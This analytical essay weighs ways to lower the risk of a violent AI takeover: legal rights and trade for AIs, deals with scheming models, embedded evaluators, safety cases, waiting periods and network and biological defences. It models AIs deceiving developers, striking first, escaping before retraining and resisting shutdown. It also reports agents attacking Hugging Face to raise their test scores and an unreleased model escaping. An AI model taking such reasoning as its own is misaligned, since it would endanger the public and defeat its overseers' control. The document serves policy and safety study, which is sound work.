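Governments could forbid companies to delete AIs needlessly or change their goals, much as they forbid cruelty to animals. Salib and Goldstein doubt that this alone would keep the peace. Companies could still make an AI work constantly for human purposes, or give nearly all its computers to a successor. In their example, an AI that obeys its exploiters gets 1,500 under such protections and the humans get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by attacking, so it does better to obey, and humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone. This peace depends on the exploitation, because if humans stopped exploiting the AI, it could get 5,000 from a surprise attack.

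The result also depends on the exact payoffs. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no level of protection would work. Peace requires that the AIs get more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000, but the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide.

Even where protections could work, AIs might not trust them. Humans would lose whatever AIs gained from the protections, so they would be tempted to withdraw them later. The temptation would be greater if humans expected AIs to grow stronger and wanted to defeat them while humans still could. AIs that foresaw this would again have a reason to attack.

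### How trade could keep the peace

A peace treaty between humans and AIs would have the same weakness, since no court would be left to enforce it after one side had destroyed the other. But courts can enforce small contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Both sides gain from such a trade and can trade again afterwards.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack. An AI would also need the right to own property, or its owner could take whatever it earned. It would need the right to sue too, or people could extract good terms by threatening to destroy it.

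The calculation ignores the possibility that trade will end, and values future gains as much as present ones. The paper says that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed, which is too optimistic. If each trade has a probability *d* of being the last, the expected total is 3/*d*, which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, the chance of trade ending in any given year would have to be less than about 20%. An AI that expects its company to replace it within a year would not meet this condition, unless its contracts and property could still serve its goals afterwards. The payoffs are only illustrative, but any AI would have to weigh what it can seize now against trade that may not last.

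Trade also leaves war possible. If one side expects an attack, it gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trying to trade. Trade therefore requires both sides to expect peace, and the authors think legal rights would help create that expectation. They would grant the rights early, while people could still easily dominate AIs, because a concession that involves a real sacrifice is more convincing than a promise.

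There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But all these people had similar basic needs, and none of these groups could make thousands of copies of its best workers. Salib and Goldstein also describe how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of being secretly Jewish, and the country lost much of its commercial class as a result. They use this example to show why traders need secure property, but it also shows that a stronger party may destroy a relationship that benefits its own country.

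### Barnett's case for freedom

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes legal rights as an alternative to control. He expects that some AIs will soon be able to plan far ahead and will want autonomy. If people shut down or modify any AI that admits to different goals, AIs have a reason to pretend to be aligned. Even an AI with harmless goals might attack first to protect itself. With legal rights, it could pursue those goals openly and would have less to gain from rebellion. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* makes the related moral argument that AIs need the liberty to pursue their own interests as well as protection from harm.

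Salib and Goldstein would limit AIs' power more than Barnett would. They would deny AIs the right to freely copy or improve themselves, and would give them little privacy, because an AI population that grew or improved quickly in secret could upset the balance of power. Barnett would welcome AIs acquiring much of the world's wealth and authority, provided they did so lawfully and the law restrained any human or AI who threatened violence.

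This argument for rights is hard to reconcile with Barnett's claim that a violent takeover is unlikely. If AIs without rights have good reason to deceive people or attack first, the risk should be considerable for as long as they have none. He may expect governments to grant rights in time, but then his low estimate depends on a large legal change that hasn't happened yet. Or he may think most AIs will be too well aligned to want a fight, in which case rights would reduce the risk less than his argument suggests.

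*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should own their weights and the computers they need to exist, and that nobody should be able to take these away. It predicts that several separate AIs would then keep one another in check, since the law would protect each of them from the others as well as from humans. Salib and Goldstein are less sure that the AIs would be independent, because copies with identical goals may act as one. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face together, which gives some support to that doubt.

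Giving an AI permanent ownership of its weights might also make it illegal to turn it off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights in general need not have this effect. Courts already balance conflicting rights, so the law could allow people to shut down a dangerous AI if they followed a fair procedure. But it may be hard to make the procedure both quick enough to stop an AI that acts in minutes and strict enough to reassure a harmless AI that nobody will shut it down without good reason.

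### Deals with misaligned AIs

A company could offer its own AI a deal, which would be much narrower than granting AIs legal rights. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical company in March 2028 that has automated software engineering and is about to build a more capable model. Its safety team doesn't know whether the current model is scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. The company could offer to pay the model for revealing that it is misaligned and for helping to make later models safe.

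Buck (2025), one of the proposal's three authors, concedes in the summary *Linkpost* that an AI capable of taking over would probably refuse a deal. A weaker scheming AI might accept because it has no better option. Its help could still be valuable, since it may know how AIs like it hide their goals and could warn people about more dangerous successors.

How much an AI would want in return for cooperating depends on its goals and its attitude to risk. Suppose it has a 50% chance of seizing everything and gets nothing if it fails. If twice as many resources are always twice as good for it, it will want at least half of everything to cooperate. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* says a risk-averse AI would accept much less, and treats risk aversion as an extra line of defence in case alignment fails. If the value an AI places on resources grew with their square root, it would settle for a quarter.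 With only a 10% chance of winning it would settle for 1%, but with a 99% chance it would still want 98%. Risk aversion therefore greatly reduces the share needed to satisfy a weak AI, but hardly helps with an AI that is almost certain to win.

A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* thought the case for offering deals was extremely strong, because some schemers may want only limited resources and would cost very little to pay. The commenter would pay an AI something for admitting it was misaligned and more for convincing evidence. That seems sensible, since an AI that wasn't misaligned could otherwise earn money by falsely confessing. The commenter also suggested making these offers in tests, treating acceptance as evidence of scheming, and looking for ways to make schemers less common. But if AIs learned that developers would train away their goals after they accepted an offer,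 they would have less reason to accept the next one.

An AI may also doubt that the offer is real. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that humans control so much of what an AI experiences that they struggle to make credible promises. Companies routinely test models in invented situations, so a model might reasonably suspect that a generous offer is another test. Some supporters of deals propose a foundation that would hold assets for AIs, with legal remedies if its trustees betrayed the AIs. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests starting with deals that the parties can complete and verify soon, so that the AI need not rely on a long-term promise. For example, a company could give an AI computing time this week, but could hardly prove that it would share its wealth in 2040.

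It is also unclear what some AIs would accept as payment, a question that Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises. Money or a promise of survival might have meant little to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face to improve their test scores. OpenAI could have offered them higher scores, but that would have rewarded them for cheating.

People would have to trust the AIs, too. *AI 2040* includes deals with misaligned AIs in 2035 as a third line of defence. One reviewer asked why those AIs would keep their word, and whether they would stay the same long enough for a promise to mean anything. In the scenario, lie detectors for AIs become reliable only in 2037. A company could pay an AI after it had done the work, but this would protect the company only against faults its staff could recognise.

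### When taking pays more than trading

Trade can prevent violence only while humans have something AIs want. Salib and Goldstein think humans could still have something to offer even after AIs surpass them at every task, because of comparative advantage. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays a slower accountant $300 instead. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because controlling a robot would use computing power it needs for something else.

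This works only if people don't need much of whatever the AI is short of. The authors accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. Comparative advantage also shows only that trading is better than not trading. The police would stop the lawyer from taking the accountant's house, but a sufficiently powerful AI might be able to take everything people own.

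One argument for peaceful deals is that war destroys resources. Suppose it destroys 20% of them and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 40% from war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 95%, they could expect 76% from war and humans only 4%. Both sides could still prefer peace, but the AIs would want more than 76% of all resources.

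Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to AIs' rights to stop them from becoming that strong. The law could forbid AIs to buy weapons or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and require them to report how they use computing power. An AI with property and contracts would have something to lose if it broke these rules. Salib and Goldstein also want people to invest in defences, which could be imperfect, such as an off-switch that works only some of the time or a system that would cripple advanced chip production if AIs attacked. Losing those chips would hurt AIs far more than people.

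These duties may be difficult to enforce. OpenAI struggled in 2026 to monitor agents that it owned and ran on its own computers, and AIs that could hire lawyers and rent computers in several countries would be harder to inspect. Salib and Goldstein recognise that a moderately powerful AI might use its rights to become overwhelmingly powerful and then attack, whereas without rights it might have attacked earlier and lost. They still expect rights to reduce the risk on balance, because in their model conflict is practically certain without rights. That conclusion is less secure if most AIs would never attack anyway, because rights would then prevent less violence but could still make a hostile AI richer.

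The authors think rights make no difference for AIs that are overwhelmingly powerful when they first appear: "We are dead either way." They expect AIs of moderate power to be the most common kind in the short and medium term. But in a fast takeoff, that period might last only months, leaving little time for trade to build trust.

### Less violence and more lawful loss of power

If AIs can own property and work for themselves, they may eventually own most of the economy. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes this kind of peaceful disempowerment. Rights could therefore prevent a violent takeover while making peaceful disempowerment more likely, which would also be a disaster to people who fear any permanent loss of human control.

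The two outcomes are also harder to separate over long periods, because a peaceful handover could later turn violent, as it might in Barnett's 2023 scenario. Suppose that without rights there is a 10% chance of an early violent takeover and a 20% chance of a peaceful handover, and that rights change these figures to 5% and 40%. If a quarter of the peaceful handovers later turned violent, the total risk of a violent takeover would be 15% with or without rights. If more than a quarter did, rights would increase the total risk.

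### Rights, deals and a pause

Salib and Goldstein write that banning dangerous, misaligned AIs until alignment improves might be wise if it were feasible. They see many political and practical obstacles to a ban, so they consider rights as something the law could offer if development continues. Barnett sees more of a conflict between rights and a pause. He would rather give AIs a lawful place in society than build the system of surveillance and coercion that he thinks a pause would require. He concedes that a short pause of known length might bring some benefits if people used it to improve how AIs are built and it had no other downsides.

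Rights would take time to establish. Legislators would have to decide which AIs qualify and whether a thousand copies of the same AI count as one owner or a thousand. Companies would presumably resist, since they now keep everything their AIs earn. A company could offer a deal much sooner, but it would have to do so while its AI was capable enough to help and too weak to expect to win by force. A late pause like Greenblatt's could extend this period from months to years. It would also slow the replacement of models, giving each AI more reason to value future trade.

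The same pause could give a misaligned AI a new reason to act. Salib and Goldstein count retraining as an attack, because it stops an AI from pursuing its goals, and researchers would spend much of the pause learning how to retrain AIs more effectively. An AI that expected to lose its goals within two years might try to escape before then. It might also accept a deal it would otherwise refuse, so a company planning a pause would have good reason to offer one before the retraining began.

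## Which other measures could lower the risk without a pause?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replied that Amodei doesn't explain this last belief, and asked whether he would still oppose a pause that every relevant country joined.

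Amodei wants companies to slow down, but he and others have also proposed measures that would let development continue. Each affects at least one of the four conditions for a takeover by force: motive, capability, opportunity and a failure of human defence. Companies can also limit and monitor the actions of an AI they don't trust, which reduces its opportunities.

### More people and computing power for alignment

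By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Alignment work could make AIs less likely to want power, while better security would give them fewer opportunities to take it.

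The benefit depends on how much of its effort a company moves to alignment. In an illustrative formula that fits Greenblatt's estimate, a hundred times as much alignment work halves the risk. By that formula, a company that raised alignment from 7% to 20% of its effort would lower the risk by about 15%. Raising it to 70% would lower the risk by about 29%, but would also cut the company's other work by two thirds, which would itself slow development.

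But extra staff can't shorten slow experiments. METR's first exercise testing a company's safeguards from the inside took one employee three weeks. If people had only two and a half months between the automation of AI R&D and the handoff, they could do three such exercises in a row and have less than two weeks left for repairs.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Amodei considered six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research projects continued. Because Anthropic moved staff and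 delayed training at the same time, any improvement in its next model won't show which measure helped more.

Outsiders also can't check how long the delay was. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough. The blogger still believes something was postponed, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

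Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This work is useful, but we can't tell from the number of fixes how many flaws remain, and an AI trying to escape may need only one.

### Outside checks

In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models and training methods. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

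Evaluators could spot training that teaches an AI bad goals or safeguards that an AI could get around. Some evidence suggests that this works. For example, METR and Redwood's trial review at OpenAI found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems.

Evaluators can also start quickly. Six METR employees were working inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's proposal. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information before publication, and METR can publicly object if it thinks the company has removed too much. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the part of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons, has less freedom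 because it needs permission to publish.

This is a big improvement on questionnaires, which METR used for an earlier report on several companies. A METR employee writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that every question needed an obvious connection to misalignment, so METR couldn't use the questions to look for unexpected dangers. The employee's friend compared the process to inspecting a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

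METR's team at Anthropic still can't normally see model architecture, and some architectures would let a model plan a takeover without leaving a readable trace. All the companies told METR in the questionnaires that they did not use these architectures, but an evaluator inside a company should be able to check this. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it.

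Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell, who works for an AI security firm, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. AI companies also choose their own evaluators, which bank managers cannot do.

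The main problem is that embedded evaluators can warn a company but can't stop it, and more staff would not change that. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would seize power, and evaluators would recognise half of such models. The risk would fall to 5% if the company held back and repaired every model the evaluators flagged, but only to 9% if it did so one time in five.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, announced in September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't solve this problem either. A company that ignored a bad result would presumably face embarrassment, which may be enough to prevent a careless release but not to make the company give up a lead worth billions.

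State laws can require AI developers to publish information or submit to audits, but this is different from requiring them to stop development. Anthropic supported three such laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' audit law, SB 315. By June 2026, Amodei no longer thought such laws were enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder. He compared this to inspecting aircraft before they fly.

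His November proposal would also let the authorities stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains. That power is essential for preventing a takeover, because unreleased models can escape, as OpenAI's did in 2026. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), but a pause on releases would not by itself prevent such an escape.

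If a regulator can stop training when a company fails an audit, the audit works as a conditional pause. Legislation will probably take much longer than the month METR needed to start working inside Anthropic. Amodei accepts that laws take time and wants companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Zvi worries that a company could write one document to satisfy a reporting law and use another to make its real decisions. A regulator would therefore need to check the company's actions as well as its documents.

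### Safety cases and waiting periods

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would require companies to have a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. To address the risk of a violent takeover, they would have to show that the AI would not attempt one or could not succeed.

If a company can't make a safety case, it has to stop, so this too is a conditional pause. The pause lasts until the fault is fixed, which might take a day if the company only has to close an internet connection. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that present methods cannot produce a safe superintelligence, no honest safety case for one could succeed, and the pause would last until somebody invented better methods. Someone who thinks alignment is easy should expect hardly any delay. People who disagree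 about how long a pause should last could therefore support the same rule.

They would probably still disagree about what counts as enough evidence. The companies' record is also discouraging, since OpenAI's September escape came only weeks after the company met its own new safety requirements. A safety case would be more convincing if someone outside the company had to approve it. Even then, much of the evidence that an AI was safe could come from tests that it recognised as tests and behaved well in.

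Amodei also wants to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve the next generation, even if no one has found a fault in it. A regulator could extend the wait. This would slow capability growth and give people time to study each model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which it can still use the model for safety and security research if it has found the model safe for internal use.

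These waits could add up. Suppose ten generations separated the first AIs able to automate AI R&D from superintelligence. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 20 to 30 months, about as long as the pause Greenblatt wants, while waits of 14 days would add less than five months. The real delay would be shorter, since companies could keep improving AI with older models, or make many improvements too small to trigger a wait. Anthropic also decides for itself which work counts as safety research, as Tech Trenches complained.

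OpenAI made a different proposal a few hours after Amodei's November essay. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A binding limit would restrict capability directly and would become a pause once AIs reached it.

### Publishing research

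Plan A would make AI companies publish their research, partly so that making a discovery first would be worth less. A company that slowed down would also fall less far behind.

Planned Obsolescence supports this total research transparency, which would also let outsiders run the same experiments as a company's researchers. They could then notice dangerous training methods without having to guess in advance what to ask. Researchers at competing companies would have the knowledge and the motive to report anyone who broke the rules. Transparency would also make it much harder for a company to build secret loyalties into an AI that governments or armies might later rely on.

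Transparency would help researchers find and correct bad motives, but one Plan A author has conceded that it would not slow the race enough by itself. Companies with the most chips would still benefit from using a discovery on a larger scale. Publication would also give careless developers the best methods, and could remove the lead a careful company might otherwise use for a late pause.

Planned Obsolescence says total transparency would be very hard to achieve, because the government would have to make some of the world's most powerful companies give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Agreeing on total transparency could be as hard as agreeing to pause. For now, Anthropic is moving more of its research into restricted computing clusters to protect its algorithms from theft.

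An easier measure is for companies to publish only their safety methods. Amodei hopes competitors will then copy good practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. Zvi objects that this works well only if Anthropic stays near the front of AI development, which also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

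### Stronger networks and biological defences

Better defences could stop a takeover even if an AI had the motive and ability to attempt one. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, argues that AI will probably help defenders of computer networks more than attackers. Software is insecure partly because companies would rather pay programmers to add features than fix bugs. If AI makes programming very cheap, companies can afford both. AI agents could also install updates and watch for intruders at hospitals and city halls that can't afford full-time security staff.

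One of the author's examples of nearly bug-free software is TeX, a typesetting program. Its creator, Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since. This pause worked quite well, but an AI developer that paused could have competitors whose systems might take over the world, a risk Knuth didn't face.

Attackers may adopt AI sooner than defenders. In September 2026, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A large company can fix a known flaw in days, but getting every hospital and city hall to fix it would probably take years. A pause would give them more time before they faced stronger AIs.

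The researcher is less sure that defenders have the advantage in biology. Governments could detect viruses earlier, develop vaccines faster, stockpile protective equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would also help against natural pandemics and human terrorists. Making AI models refuse to answer dangerous questions can only gain time for this work, because freely available models keep improving.

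These defences would make it harder for an AI to use a virus as a weapon, but would do nothing against an AI that controlled armed drones. They are likely to work best against AIs not much smarter than the defenders. A far more intelligent attacker could predict what defenders would do and find methods they had never thought of. Hardening can therefore provide some of the protection a pause would give against weaker AIs, but probably not against superintelligence.

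### Fewer accidents and fewer warnings

Some philosophers argue that preventing accidents could make a catastrophe more likely. In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine how humanity might survive the arrival of extremely powerful AI. One way is a lasting ban on dangerous AI research. They argue that people won't support a ban unless they see AI do serious harm, so safety work that makes accidents rarer and milder may leave the public complacent. If humanity can survive only with a ban, that work increases the danger. They suggest it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

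Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also doubt that accidents would lead to a ban. AI companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, while a very large one might come too late. A deceptive AI might cause no accidents until it was strong enough to win. People who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also struggle to use it as a convincing argument for safety.

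A rough calculation suggests how much safety work must achieve to outweigh the lost warnings. Suppose the risk of takeover is 20% without a ban and 5% with one, and that preventing accidents lowers the chance of a ban from 30% to 20%. If safety work did nothing else, the overall risk would rise from 15.5% to 17%. But if it also lowered the risk without a ban from 20% to about 18%, the overall risk would stay at about 15.5%. Greenblatt expects serious safety work to reduce the risk by much more than that. Yudkowsky and Soares expect very little from present methods, so they have more reason to worry about losing the warnings.

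The events of 2026 also suggest that an incident short of disaster can serve as a warning. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, yet Amodei cites it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Embedded evaluators and a legal duty to disclose incidents would make such near misses more visible, so some safety measures could prevent accidents without hiding the danger. Still, near misses have so far led to short pauses and voluntary promises, not to a ban.

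Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on anger about lost jobs. They think rapid automation could unite workers in many countries behind a ban, so their plan might mean supporting policies that speed up automation in the short run. They admit that mass unemployment could produce authoritarian governments, or more skilled people willing to misuse AI. Workers might also demand an end to alignment research. Like letting accidents happen, the plan accepts more danger now in the hope of a political reaction that may not come.

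### Comparing the measures

The table shows which conditions for a forcible takeover each measure could make less likely, assuming that companies or governments carry it out seriously.

| Measure | Motive | Capability | Opportunity | Failure of defence | Relation to a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving effort to alignment and security | Yes | Only if the shift is large | Yes | No | Adds work but little time |
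| Embedded evaluators, the accord and audits | Yes | No | Yes | No | Can justify a halt but not force one |
| Legal power to stop training or use | Yes | Yes, during a halt | Yes | No | Conditional pause |
| Safety cases | Yes | Yes, during a halt | Yes | No | Conditional pause of unknown length |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days after each large advance | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | A series of short, partial pauses |
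| Publishing all research | Yes | Uncertain | Partly | No | Makes a pause easier to check, but needs wide agreement |
| Hardening networks | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partial substitute against weaker AIs |
| Biological defences | No | No | No | Yes | Partial substitute against attacks with viruses |
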